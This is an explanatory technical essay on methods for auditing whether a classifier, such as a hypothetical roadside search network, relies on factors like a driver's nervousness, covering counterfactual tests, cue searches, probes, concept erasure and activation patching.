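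The pairs then differ in more than the factor, so a flip does not prove that the factor caused it. In the hiring example, the women the model rejected had much less work experience than their male counterparts, and the model was using experience. Black and colleagues recommend treating such results as a starting point for causal tests. The method also requires a measure of how different two people are, and there is no obvious measure for two video recordings.

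### Direct and total effects

A nervous driver may also contradict himself, and the trooper may respond with more questions. The auditor has to decide whether these consequences should differ between the two versions.

Let V be the signs of nervousness in the driver's voice and face, and let C be the consequences in the rest of the stop. If f is the network's score, then:

direct effect = f(V nervous, C calm) − f(V calm, C calm)

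total effect = f(V nervous, C nervous) − f(V calm, C calm)

Suppose a shaky voice adds 0.05 to the score, a contradiction adds 0.15, and each of two extra questions adds 0.1. The direct effect of the shaky voice is 0.05 and its total effect is 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, a driver who would score 0.3 when calm scores 0.35 if only his voice changes, and the system lets him go. If the contradiction and extra questions follow, he scores 0.70 and the system flags him.

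An edit that preserves every word measures only the direct effect, so a network could pass this test while relying heavily on the trooper's reaction to nervousness. Measuring the total effect requires a causal model of what the driver and the trooper would have said. Black and colleagues describe the same difficulty with discrimination tests. Changing only a person's recorded sex misses features correlated with it, but changing those features too requires causal knowledge that auditors often lack. A wrong causal model can mislead them.

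The law gives some guidance about which consequences to hold fixed. Courts treat inconsistent answers as a separate factor, which is a reason to keep them the same in both versions. There is a better case for letting the extra questions change, since they partly record the trooper's impression that the driver was nervous. Pauses are harder to classify, because in *Smart* they counted towards both nervousness and doubtful travel plans. An auditor can report both effects, stating what changed in each.

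### Methods that need no edited pairs

Two methods from 2016 test a model's reliance on a factor by altering a whole dataset with a fixed procedure. They were designed for tables of named inputs.

Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, replace one input at a time with random values:

1. Choose a quantity of interest Q, such as the share of women whom a model hires.
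2. Replace input i in every case with a value drawn at random from the dataset, and leave the other inputs alone.
3. Run the model again. The influence of input i is the original Q minus the new Q.

In one example, a moving company's model receives applicants' sex and their ability to lift heavy weights. The two are correlated, but if the model uses only lifting ability, randomly replacing each applicant's sex changes no decisions, so the influence of sex is zero.

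They compared this measure with ordinary correlation by training models to predict income from US census data, with and without sex as an input. For logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, leaving sex out barely changed the correlation between sex and the prediction, which fell from 0.218 to 0.215, but the influence of sex fell from 0.036 to exactly zero. Like attributions that break correlations, this measure is zero for any factor that the model does not receive as an input, including nervousness in the roadside system.

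The method can still find proxies if the auditor sets Q to the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The model treats the groups differently through any input that widens this gap. In one income model, marital status had more influence than sex on the gap between men and women.

Changing a single input often doesn't affect a classifier's decision. For more than half of the 19,537 people tested with one income model, randomly changing any one input left the prediction the same. Datta, Sen and Zick therefore also replace sets of inputs together and use Shapley values to divide the effect among the inputs. Someone auditing a video classifier would still have to decide which of billions of numbers to replace together.

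Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, instead remove a factor's traces from all the other inputs. Suppose the median pause is three seconds for nervous drivers and one second for calm ones. Their procedure changes both medians to two seconds and likewise matches the two groups' pauses at every other rank, from shortest to longest. Drivers keep their order within each group, but a pause's length no longer reveals which group a driver belongs to. After altering every input this way, the auditor runs the unchanged model on the new data and measures how much accuracy it loses or how many of its decisions change.

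One test of the procedure used 6,000 artificial cases in which input A was the case's number, B was twice A and C was the negative of A. A decision tree learned to classify the cases perfectly using A alone. Randomly shuffling B or C did not affect the tree, but removing the traces of either one from the other inputs reduced its accuracy to 53%, because A contained the same information.

Counting changed decisions can be more informative than measuring the loss of accuracy. On a set of German credit records, the models performed poorly and the accuracy results were noisy, but counting changed decisions gave a clearer ranking of the inputs.

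Adler and colleagues acknowledge that treating one input at a time may leave some of the factor's influence in place. If nervous and calm drivers pause equally often and look away equally often, but only nervous drivers do both at the same moment, neither input needs to change. The two inputs together would still reveal nervousness.

Neither method can tell whether nervousness causes a cue. The invented search systems illustrate this:

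| The system flags on | Change in flag rate after a perfect edit from calm to nervous | Influence of the cue on the gap between nervous and calm drivers | Decisions that change after removing traces of nervousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech cue S | 80 points | 80 points | 40% |
| Slow speech from tiredness | 0 | 44 points | 22% |
| Trip cue T | 0 | 3 points | 1.5% |

The system that uses S flags 90% of nervous drivers and 10% of calm ones. Randomising S gives both groups the same rate, closing the 80-point gap. Adler and colleagues' procedure makes S appear in 50% of each group, which reverses the decision for 40% of drivers. The system that uses slow speech flags 50% of nervous drivers and 6% of calm ones only because tired drivers are often nervous, but both methods give it a large score.

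To make the edit correctly, the auditor has to know how nervousness affects speech. In this example nervousness does not affect the speed of speech, so a perfect edit would leave speed unchanged. An auditor who wrongly believed that nervousness slows speech would slow down the nervous versions and conclude that the system relies on nervousness.

*Disentangling Influence* (Marx, Phillips and Friedler, 2019), a later paper by some of the same researchers, extends the approach to individual decisions. It uses a representation that separates a factor from the rest of a case, so the auditor can measure how much the factor influenced one person's result through its proxies. The method depends on a clean separation, which the work on accent editing suggests is hard to achieve for speech.

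### Test cases built from a legal rule

An auditor who can write down the rule a system should follow can test each condition of the rule separately. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, call this rationale evaluation. They first check that a model is accurate on ordinary cases. They then build a test set in which one condition varies and all the others are satisfied. A model can do well on this set only if it has learned the condition that varies.

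Their main example is a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital, which Trevor Bench-Capon devised for a similar experiment in 1993. An applicant must meet all six conditions:

- be at least 60 if a woman, or 65 if a man
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions
- be the patient's spouse
- not be absent from the UK
- have no more than £3,000 in capital
- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient

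The researchers generated applications with 12 relevant inputs and 52 irrelevant ones, half of them eligible, and trained small neural networks on them. The table gives average accuracy over 50 runs for networks with one hidden layer:

| Training cases | Ordinary test | Age and sex condition | Distance and patient condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, refusals can fail several conditions | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
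| 50,000, refusals can fail several conditions | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400, refusals fail exactly one condition | 96.1% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000, refusals fail exactly one condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The first networks were 99% accurate on ordinary cases but did no better than guessing on these two conditions. In the ordinary data, ineligible applicants failed about four conditions on average, so a network that used only four of the six could classify 98.95% of cases correctly. Training on applicants who failed exactly one condition largely fixed the problem. When the researchers reduced the rule to the two difficult conditions and removed the irrelevant inputs, the networks learned both well from either kind of data.

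Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, checked whether attributions would have revealed the problem. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, SHAP gave low scores to sex, distance and the type of patient, which was a useful warning. For the network trained on 50,000, SHAP gave high scores to distance and the type of patient, although the network got only 64% of the cases for the condition involving those two inputs right. The scores showed that the network used these inputs, but not that it combined them wrongly.

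The other example used real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must repair damage they have caused. Ten yes-or-no facts decide the outcome, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 cases, which covered about a third of the possibilities, scored 98% to 99% on an ordinary test and 91% to 94% on the test for imputability (whether the act can be attributed to the person). But the correct answer was "yes" in 87.5% of the imputability cases. Where it was "no", Steging and colleagues report that the network with three hidden layers was wrong 87.5% of the time. The accuracy figures imply a somewhat lower error rate on these cases, between about half and three quarters, but this is still a serious failure where the condition matters.

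Steging, Renooij and colleagues later released the rules and datasets in *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law* for other researchers to use. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) presents a related test of language models, using generated puzzles about conflicting witnesses. Leading models of the time often failed even simple puzzles.

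For the roadside system, the auditor would first have to turn the courts' decisions and the operators' stated rationale into testable conditions. Three of the test sets might look like this:

| Condition | What stays fixed | What varies | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervousness alone is not enough | An unremarkable trip | The driver's manner, from calm to very nervous | The system never flags the driver |
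| Refusing consent does not count | A borderline trip and a calm driver | Whether the driver agrees to a search | The decision stays the same |
| Travel plans count | A calm driver | The trip, from plausible to implausible | The system flags only implausible trips |

The second set uses borderline trips because a small influence can change the decision only if the score is already near the threshold. The auditor would also need a set with borderline trips to test for nervousness, but the courts allow nervousness some weight, so the auditor would have to decide how many flips are too many.

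An ordinary test could easily miss a failure on the first condition. Suppose 300 of 10,000 held-out stops involve a very nervous driver on an unremarkable trip, and the system flags 40% of them. Those 120 flags can reduce its accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. In a test set made up only of such stops, the system would fail 40% of the time.

The benefit networks learned from labels that followed the rule, whereas the roadside network learned from what officers found in cars. The law sets the required results in the table, so a network that meets them may be less accurate at predicting whether a car contains drugs.

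The auditor could make the recordings by hiring actors to repeat the same conversation in different manners. This would keep the speaker's age and accent the same and avoid traces of editing software. But actors may perform what people expect nervousness to look like, and the recruiters in the mock interviews expected the wrong signs. A network trained on real drivers might not respond to the performance even if it responds to real nervousness.

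Each test set covers a condition that someone thought to test. No one would build a set for the camera's unit number without already suspecting that the classifier relies on it. Finding unsuspected factors requires a search, which is the purpose of methods such as UNMASK.

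## Searching for a factor nobody has named

The roadside recordings contain thousands of things that might affect the score, from the trooper's tone of voice to the light at dusk, and editing the recordings for each one would take too long. Most searches for an unsuspected factor therefore follow the same pattern. The auditor collects many candidate factors, uses statistics to discard most of them, and then changes the remaining ones in real cases to see whether the model's output moves. (Researchers have built a similar search for factors that language models leave out of their written reasons.)

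### Cues written as rules

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole search for unnamed factors in text classifiers. Its main test used models that decide whether a hypothesis sentence follows from a premise sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers already knew some of the shortcuts in this task. For example, contradictions in the training data contain unusually many negative words, so a classifier can do well by looking for words like "never" instead of comparing the sentences.

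The search has five steps:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels. It proposes surface patterns that recur but should not decide the answer, and writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any example.
2. Another language model checks that each rule matches its description and sends faulty ones back for rewriting. A program then merges rules that are nearly the same.
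3. The program runs every rule on 5,000 examples, which it divides into two separate parts. A rule must show a clear association with a label in one part, after a correction for the number of tests, and again in the other.
4. The classifier receives examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label. If it still predicts the cue's label unusually often, the rule goes on to the last step.
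5. A language model edits examples so that the rule becomes false but the correct answer stays the same. The code confirms that the cue has gone, and another language model checks the meaning. The cue counts as used if the edits lower the classifier's average probability for the cue's label by more than 3 percentage points, and by more than chance would explain.

For the sentence task, the language model proposed 625 candidates. Repairs and merging reduced these to 172, and after the statistical tests Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten with the best scores. The table shows five of them. The odds ratio is how many times higher the odds of the label are when the cue is present. When the hypothesis contained a negative word, 53% of pairs were contradictions, compared with about 28% of the other pairs, an odds ratio of 2.9. The drops appear to be for BERT, one of the two older language models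 they tested.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's examples with the cue | Drop after removing the cue | Models that use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.5 | 88.5% | 15.0 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neither | 3.3 | 9.1% | 11.1 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Negative word in the hypothesis | Contradicts | 2.9 | 31.6% | 7.9 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
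| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradicts | 5.4 | 4.2% | 6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradicts | 10.0 | 1.0% | 7.4 points | Neither |

The edits confirmed nine of the ten cues on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same results in three training runs. The cue with the highest odds ratio was not confirmed on either model. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses the cue, but this failure is weak evidence for that. Removing the cue lowered the probability almost as much as removing a negative word did, and the cue appears in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples. The three cues that only BERT uses are better evidence. They passed the same statistical tests, but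 removing them changed RoBERTa's probabilities by less than 3 points, a change indistinguishable from zero in every run.

### Why a classifier may ignore a useful cue

In the invented search example, the odds that a driver carries drugs are 2.7 times as high with the speech cue S as without it, so S would probably pass a statistical screen even for the system that flags drivers based only on the trip cue T.

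A trained network may not use a cue because it gets the same information from another source. If the trip details reveal that a driver travelled overnight, slow speech from tiredness adds no information, and training could produce an equally accurate network that never uses it. A rare cue also has little effect on training, because it changes the penalty in only a few cases. RoBERTa had more general training than BERT before it was trained on this task, which may have given it better ways to recognise a contradiction.

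Ravuru and Srivastava also searched for cues in two collections of film reviews, where the task is to decide whether a review is positive or negative. They found ten cues in each, such as "stupid" for negative reviews and "superb" for positive ones. Only five in one collection and eight in the other were common enough to test with edits. None passed the test, and the average change in probability was under 1 point. They had expected this, because such words express what the classifier is supposed to detect.

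The classifier may still rely on negative words despite this result. The edits had to preserve the correct answer, so they presumably replaced "stupid" with some other criticism, and the classifier could respond to that instead. Similarly, if an auditor of the roadside system removed a driver's long pauses but left the shaking hands, the score might stay the same even if the network relied heavily on nervousness.

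A further test, on two classifiers that detect abusive online comments, came closer to finding a disfavoured factor. The search began with 1,695 candidate cues and again kept ten. Six of these contained words for religion, race or sexual orientation, although the search had no labels for these groups. Both classifiers used all ten cues, at least when the edits removed several at once. A simpler search for single words that predict abuse returned only insults.

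The cue with the largest effect was the presence of words such as "idiot", which is a reasonable ground for calling a comment abusive. UNMASK can therefore show that a classifier uses a cue, but a person still has to decide whether the classifier should use it.

### Clusters of attribution maps

Rules of this kind work on text because a program can look for a word. A video frame offers only the brightness of dots, so researchers who search images often start from attribution maps. But maps of individual predictions cannot establish that a model consistently avoids spurious cues, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.)

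*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a method in which a computer sorts the maps before a person looks at them. The method computes a map for every image in a category by passing the output score back through the model and dividing it among the inputs. A program then compares the maps and groups those that are much more similar to each other than to the rest. A person looks at examples from each group and works out what they have in common.

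They tried this on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One classifier, an older type that is not a neural network, recognised horses in four ways. One group of maps highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two groups highlighted a source tag in the corner, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

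The researchers had already noticed the tag by looking at single maps. The clustering also revealed a factor they had missed in a neural network, even after inspecting maps for all 20 categories. The network accepted only square images, so software had filled in the borders of the others. The filling around aeroplanes was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to treat plain blue borders as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing how the borders were filled strongly affected the network's output.

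For the roadside system, this method might well find the unit number printed in the corner of the frame, because maps that highlight the same corner look alike. It would be less likely to find nervousness, because one driver's map might highlight a hand on the steering wheel and another's a few seconds of silence, and the method wouldn't group maps that look so different.

### Pictures altered to change the prediction

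A map also doesn't show how an image would have to change to alter the network's output. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces and found that its map highlighted almost the entire face. The map did not show whether, for example, a smoother forehead would lower the network's age estimate.

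Generated images can show what change to a picture alters a classifier's prediction. In 2023, DeGrave and colleagues altered pictures of skin lesions until melanoma classifiers changed their predictions, and asked dermatologists to describe the differences. The classifiers responded to the lesion's pigmentation, as doctors do, but also to the picture's colour balance and the texture of the surrounding skin.

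Ludwig and Mullainathan used this approach to study judges. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the judge must consider the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. The researchers trained a network on 22,696 arrests to predict the judge's decision from the defendant's mugshot alone, and tested it on 9,604 others. They set aside another 19,009 arrests until a journal had accepted the article, then repeated the main analyses on them and got similar results.

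The network predicted detention from the photograph alone with an AUC of 62.5%. Adding the charge, criminal record, age and sex raised the AUC to 78.0%. Guessing would give 50%, so the face accounts for (62.5 − 50) / (78 − 50), or 45%, of the full model's improvement over guessing. By another measure of accuracy, the share is 27%. Judges detained 23.3% of defendants overall, but the rate differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter with the highest scores from the photograph and the quarter with the lowest, compared with only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

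The network's predictions might have reflected only familiar biases. To check, the researchers collected ratings of skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also asked people to guess which of two defendants, matched for sex, race and age, a judge had detained. Of these guesses, 51.4% were right. These ratings and guesses, together with age, sex and race, explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions.

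To find out what else the classifier was using, they trained a second system to generate realistic mugshots. It has two competing networks, one that produces faces and one that is trained to tell them from real ones. A program then altered a generated face step by step to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention. It used only faces that the generator could produce, because changing the pixels directly gives a picture that no longer looks like a face. In one pair of images, two versions of the same man had predicted chances of 13% and 41%.

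The researchers asked other people to interpret the pairs, to avoid reading their own ideas into them. They first tested the procedure on pairs that differed in age, without telling the participants what differed. People picked the older face in 97.8% of the pairs, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. Then 54 people looked at pairs that differed in predicted detention and guessed which face had the higher risk, learning the answer after each pair. Their accuracy rose from close to chance to 67% after 30 pairs. When asked what distinguished the faces, nearly 40% mentioned grooming; the better-groomed face had the lower risk.

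People might agree on a name for the factor and still be wrong, so 343 other people rated the real mugshots for grooming. Their ratings correlated with the network's predictions, and adjusting for the known factors barely changed the relationship.

To find another feature, the researchers then trained a new network on pairs of detained and released defendants who matched in grooming and skin tone, so that it could not use either to tell them apart, and generated new faces. This time about 22% of the comments described a heavy or full face, which was also associated with a lower risk. In the table, one standard deviation is a typical difference between two people's ratings.

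| Feature | Change in predicted detention for one standard deviation more | Change in judges' actual detention rate | Gap in actual rates between top and bottom quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed | −1.7 points | −2.0 points | 5.5 points |
| Heavy-faced | −2.2 points | −2.8 points | 7.0 points |

Controlling for all the other facial factors hardly changed the link between a heavy face and judges' actual decisions, but it cut the link between grooming and those decisions by about half, leaving it only marginally significant.

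People who work in the courts did not seem to know about either feature. The researchers asked 15 staff of a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide, and the only aspect of appearance they raised was race. After looking at mugshots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

Judges might still have been using the face as a sign of real risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan calculated how strongly the network's score would have to predict re-arrest to justify the weight judges gave to the face. Among released defendants, the link was only about half that strong. Nobody can observe whether detained defendants would have been re-arrested, but the link among them would have to be almost five times as strong as among the released to make up the difference. The researchers tentatively conclude that the judges were making a mistake.

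The study leaves open whether grooming and heavy faces cause judges' detention decisions. In an experiment, the researchers randomly altered these features in generated mugshots, attached random charges and criminal records, and asked members of the public which defendants they would detain. Participants more often chose the less groomed and the thinner-faced defendants. But they were not judges, and a real hearing provides far more information.

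An auditor of the roadside system could skip this last step from a network to a judge, because the network itself makes the decision. The auditor would generate pairs of recordings, one with a high score and one with a low score, and ask people what differs. They might say that the driver with the higher score fidgets or takes longer to answer. Other people would then rate real recordings for fidgeting, and the auditor would compare their ratings with the network's scores. The auditor should then run a paired test, because altering a face or a recording can change several things at once, and people may name one that has no effect on the network.

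Generating a realistic traffic stop is much harder than generating a face against a grey background. The method can also reveal only features that the generator can vary. If the generator never learned to produce a trembling voice, no pair of recordings will differ in that way.

### Traces in the weights

Engineers often build a classifier by fine-tuning, which means training a general model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) look for an unwanted factor in the resulting changes to the weights, without needing labels for that factor.

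The changes in one layer form a table of numbers, ΔW. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites the table as a sum:

ΔW = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one pattern in the layer's input, v, by adding one pattern, u, to its output. The number s is the term's strength, and the strongest term comes first. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues proved that the first term approximates the spurious factor under three assumptions:

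- Every training example pushes the weights in the same direction as far as the factor is concerned, though some push harder than others.
- The task is complex, so learning it changes the weights in many different directions.
- The factor's push is much stronger than the task's, because the original model had no reason to expect the factor and the task to go together.

Let a be the average strength of the factor's push, m the size of the task's average push, and r the number of directions over which the task spreads. With plenty of training examples, the match between the first term and the factor, where 1 is perfect, is at least about

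1 − 2m / (a√r)

If the factor's push is five times as strong as the task's and the task spreads over 16 directions, the match is at least 1 − 2/(5 × 4) = 0.9. If the two pushes are equally strong and the task spreads over four directions, the formula gives a lower bound of zero, which guarantees nothing.

To test the idea, the researchers fine-tuned language models, found the first term in each layer, and repeated the fine-tuning while blocking changes along that term. This removed the unwanted behaviour, which should not have happened if the term represented something else.

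In one test, they trained a model to write insecure code, training that also makes models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Blocking the first term cut harmful answers from 59.1% to zero but barely changed the share of insecure code (92.3% compared with 93.9%). In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, the block cut harmful answers to other questions from 2.7% to 0.5%. They trained another model on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it by right-leaning writers. Its chance of giving a right-leaning answer on other political topics rose from 34% to 47% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 40% with the block.

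These models wrote text rather than classifying inputs. The researchers also chose datasets that seemed to fit their assumptions, and they knew which factor to look for when they measured the results. The roadside network may not fit those assumptions as well. Training it to decide whether to search a car might change the weights in only a few directions, and nervousness might be just one of several cues of similar strength. The strongest term could then be a mixture of travel plans and nervousness, or the task itself. Even if it were nervousness, the auditor would have only two lists of numbers per layer, and would still have to find out which recordings activate them and what those recordings have in common.

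### What a search can miss

Testing many candidates makes each one harder to confirm. In UNMASK's sentence task, 172 rules and three labels give 516 possible associations. If none were real and the program accepted any result that chance would produce one time in 20, about 26 would pass. The correction for multiple tests prevents this by requiring stronger evidence. If only one of the 516 is real, it passes only if chance would produce its result less than about once in 10,000 tries.

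The paired test of nervousness, which gave a statistic of 16 from 1,000 edited recordings, can be used to estimate how many more recordings an auditor needs when nobody has named the factor. If decisions flipped at the same rates, an auditor who had named nervousness in advance would need about 240 recordings to reach the usual cut-off of 3.84. An auditor testing it as one of 516 candidates would need a statistic of about 15.2, and therefore about 950 recordings. Reducing the candidates to ten beforehand would lower the number to about 490, but that screening requires separate recordings. The problem is worst for rare factors, because few recordings contain them.

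A search can also find only what its proposer can express. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their rules cannot capture a writer's style or a text's general topic. In the abusive comments, the search recovered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked, but missed men and women. Ludwig and Mullainathan's method depends on participants describing a difference in words, so it cannot produce a concept that people do not yet have.

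For this reason, a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. Ravuru and Srivastava also looked for cues in a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, and in one part of the collection, none of the 95 candidates was significant. They could not tell whether that part contained no such cues or only cues that their rules could not describe. An auditor would have the same doubt if no candidate in a search of the roadside recordings resembled nervousness.

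## Reading and changing the network's internal state

It is hard to edit a recording so that only the driver's nervousness changes. An auditor with access to the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, can instead look for nervousness in them and change it there. For this, the operators must hand over the network or run the auditor's code on it, which a paired test does not require.

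| Method | What the auditor supplies | What the method does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Recordings labelled nervous or calm | Trains a small model on the activations | How accurately the activations reveal nervousness |
| Concept activation vector | Examples of nervousness, random examples and flagged recordings | Calculates the effect of a small push towards nervousness | The share of flagged recordings whose score would rise |
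| Erasure | Recordings labelled nervous or calm | Removes the difference between the two groups' activations | The decisions that change |
| Activation swapping | A nervous and a calm version of one stop | Copies activations from one run into the other | The change in the score |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many unlabelled recordings | Splits the activations into simpler parts | A list of active parts for each recording |

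Probes and sparse autoencoders only read the activations, so on their own they can show what a network represents but not what it uses. Erasure and swapping alter the activations and let the network finish its calculation, so a change in the decision is evidence that the network uses the altered information.

### Probes and concept vectors

To train a probe, the auditor runs labelled recordings through the network and saves the activations of one layer, a₁ to aₙ. The probe is usually a linear classifier, which calls a driver nervous if

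v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ + c

is positive. Training picks the weights v and the constant c. A layer can have hundreds of activations, enough to fit a few dozen drivers by chance, so the auditor should test the probe on other drivers.

A successful probe again measures proxy capacity, this time inside the network. A probe could also succeed on the system that flags on the trip cue T, particularly if its engineers started from a general speech model that already distinguished shaky voices from steady ones. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts, points out that a network cannot use a factor if its activations carry no information about it. But a failed linear probe does not show that the information is absent, because the probe can miss information that later layers can extract.

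In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) test whether the output is sensitive to what a probe finds. They train a linear classifier to separate examples of a concept, such as striped objects, from random examples. Its weights, scaled to length 1, form the concept activation vector v. For each case in a category, they take the dot product of v and the gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes with each activation.

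Suppose a layer has only two activations and the vector for nervousness is (0.6, 0.8). If the network's total rises by 0.5 for each unit of the first activation and falls by 0.2 for each unit of the second, the sensitivity to nervousness is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.14. Because the sensitivity is positive, a small push towards nervousness would raise the driver's score. The method reports the share of cases with a positive sensitivity. Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random examples, and accept a concept only if the shares differ significantly from 0.5.

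The share does not measure the size of the effect. It is 1 both for a network that adds a trivial amount to every nervous driver's score and for one that flags people for nervousness alone, although courts would treat the two very differently. *α-TCAV* (2026) interprets values near 0.5 as a neutral influence, but such values could also occur when nervousness raises half of the scores and lowers the other half.

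The vector may not represent nervousness, so an auditor can check it by listening to the recordings that lie furthest along it. In a similar check, Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector they had made for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that these vectors can mix several concepts and can be inconsistent from one layer to the next.

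*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that noise can also make the scores from widely used vectors arbitrary. For example, one activation might contain nervousness plus road noise and another only the road noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its vector is (0.71, −0.71). If the network's score depends only on road noise, the sensitivity is −0.71, as if nervousness lowered the score. The difference between the two groups' average activations would give the vector (1, 0) and a correct sensitivity of zero. Concept activation also missed the blur that Adebayo and colleagues planted, which suggests it may miss a factor as diffuse as nervousness.

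### Erasing nervousness

Instead of calculating the effect of a small push, the auditor can remove the direction and see what the network decides. For activations a and a direction v of length 1, the formula is

a′ = a − (a · v − b) v

Here a · v is how far the activations lie along the direction, and b is the value that a · v should have for every driver after the edit. The value of b can be zero or something more neutral, such as the midpoint between the averages for nervous and calm drivers.

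If the same two activations are a = (5, 0) for one driver, and b = 1, then a · v = 3 and the edit subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8), leaving (3.8, −1.6). The network's total falls by 2 × 0.14 = 0.28. If the total was 0.10 before, the estimated chance of drugs drops from 52.5% to 45.5%, and a system with a 50% threshold no longer flags this driver.

After one probe's direction is gone, another probe may still find nervousness. *LEACE* proved that no linear classifier can improve on a constant guess exactly when the groups have the same average activations. It also derived the smallest edit that achieves this:

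a′ = a − W⁻¹PW(a − μ)

In this formula, μ is the overall average. W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally, P keeps only the part along the direction that separates the groups' averages, and W⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. A deep network can carry the same information by several routes, so the method can also be applied to each layer in turn.

The guarantee does not cover non-linear traces. Suppose half of nervous drivers speak much faster than usual, which gives an activation x the value 1, and the other half speak much slower, which gives it −1. Calm drivers have 0. The average of x is then 0 for both nervous and calm drivers, so the edit leaves x unchanged. The next layer can still compute max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is 1 for every nervous driver and 0 for every calm one. The network's decisions would stay the same after the edit, and the auditor could wrongly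 clear it.

Erasure can also change decisions that never depended on nervousness. After erasure, any score that is a weighted sum of the activations must have the same average for nervous and calm drivers. Erasure would therefore change a score based on slow speech caused by tiredness rather than nervousness, as would the two methods from 2016 that alter a whole dataset.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that whenever the factor and the label go together, linear erasure must either destroy the linear signal about the label or leave the factor readable among cases with the same label. In the first invented set of drivers, 18.2% of nervous drivers carry drugs, compared with 6.0% of calm ones. Suppose that carriers score d higher than other drivers, whether nervous or calm. The average scores of nervous and calm drivers can then be equal only if nervous drivers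 score 0.122 × d lower than calm drivers whose cars contain the same things. A network that treated nervous and calm drivers alike before the erasure would therefore favour the nervous ones afterwards.

The test used 19,237 chest X-rays. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images that showed a chest tube and in 11% of the others. After erasure with *LEACE*, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Testing all patients together might have reassured an auditor, because a model that predicted the tube across the whole group did worse than one that predicted it from the diagnosis alone.

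An auditor should therefore also erase some unrelated directions of similar size. If those edits change about as many decisions as erasing nervousness does, then erasing nervousness probably changed decisions by damaging the network.

### Swapping activations between two cases

Activation swapping, often called activation patching, starts from two versions of a case. The auditor runs the nervous version of a stop and saves the activations of some part of the network. During a run of the calm version, the auditor replaces that part's activations with the saved ones. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the part's effect as

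effect = m(calm version, with the part's activations from the nervous version) − m(calm version)

where m is the output of interest. Their example concerns grammar: the two inputs are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and m compares the chances of "is" and "are" as the next word.

Suppose the roadside network gives the calm version a score of 0.30 and the nervous version 0.45. If copying one group of units' activations from the nervous run into the calm run raises the calm score to 0.42, that group accounts for 0.12 of the 0.15 difference. The auditor should also copy calm activations into the nervous run. If two groups both signal nervousness and either is enough to raise the score, silencing only one leaves the score unchanged, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the silenced group has no role.

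Swapping in activations from a real input is less likely than setting them to zero to push the network into a state it never normally reaches. However, the method depends on the two recordings being well matched. If the edit that made the driver sound nervous also shifted the accent, the swap transfers the accent too.

Testing every unit this way would take millions of runs. Marks and colleagues approximate each unit's effect by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two activations, which covers all the units with two forward runs and one backward pass. Because it relies on a gradient, the approximation can miss an effect that has levelled off, and it underestimated effects in the earliest layers. They therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activations, as Integrated Gradients does for inputs.

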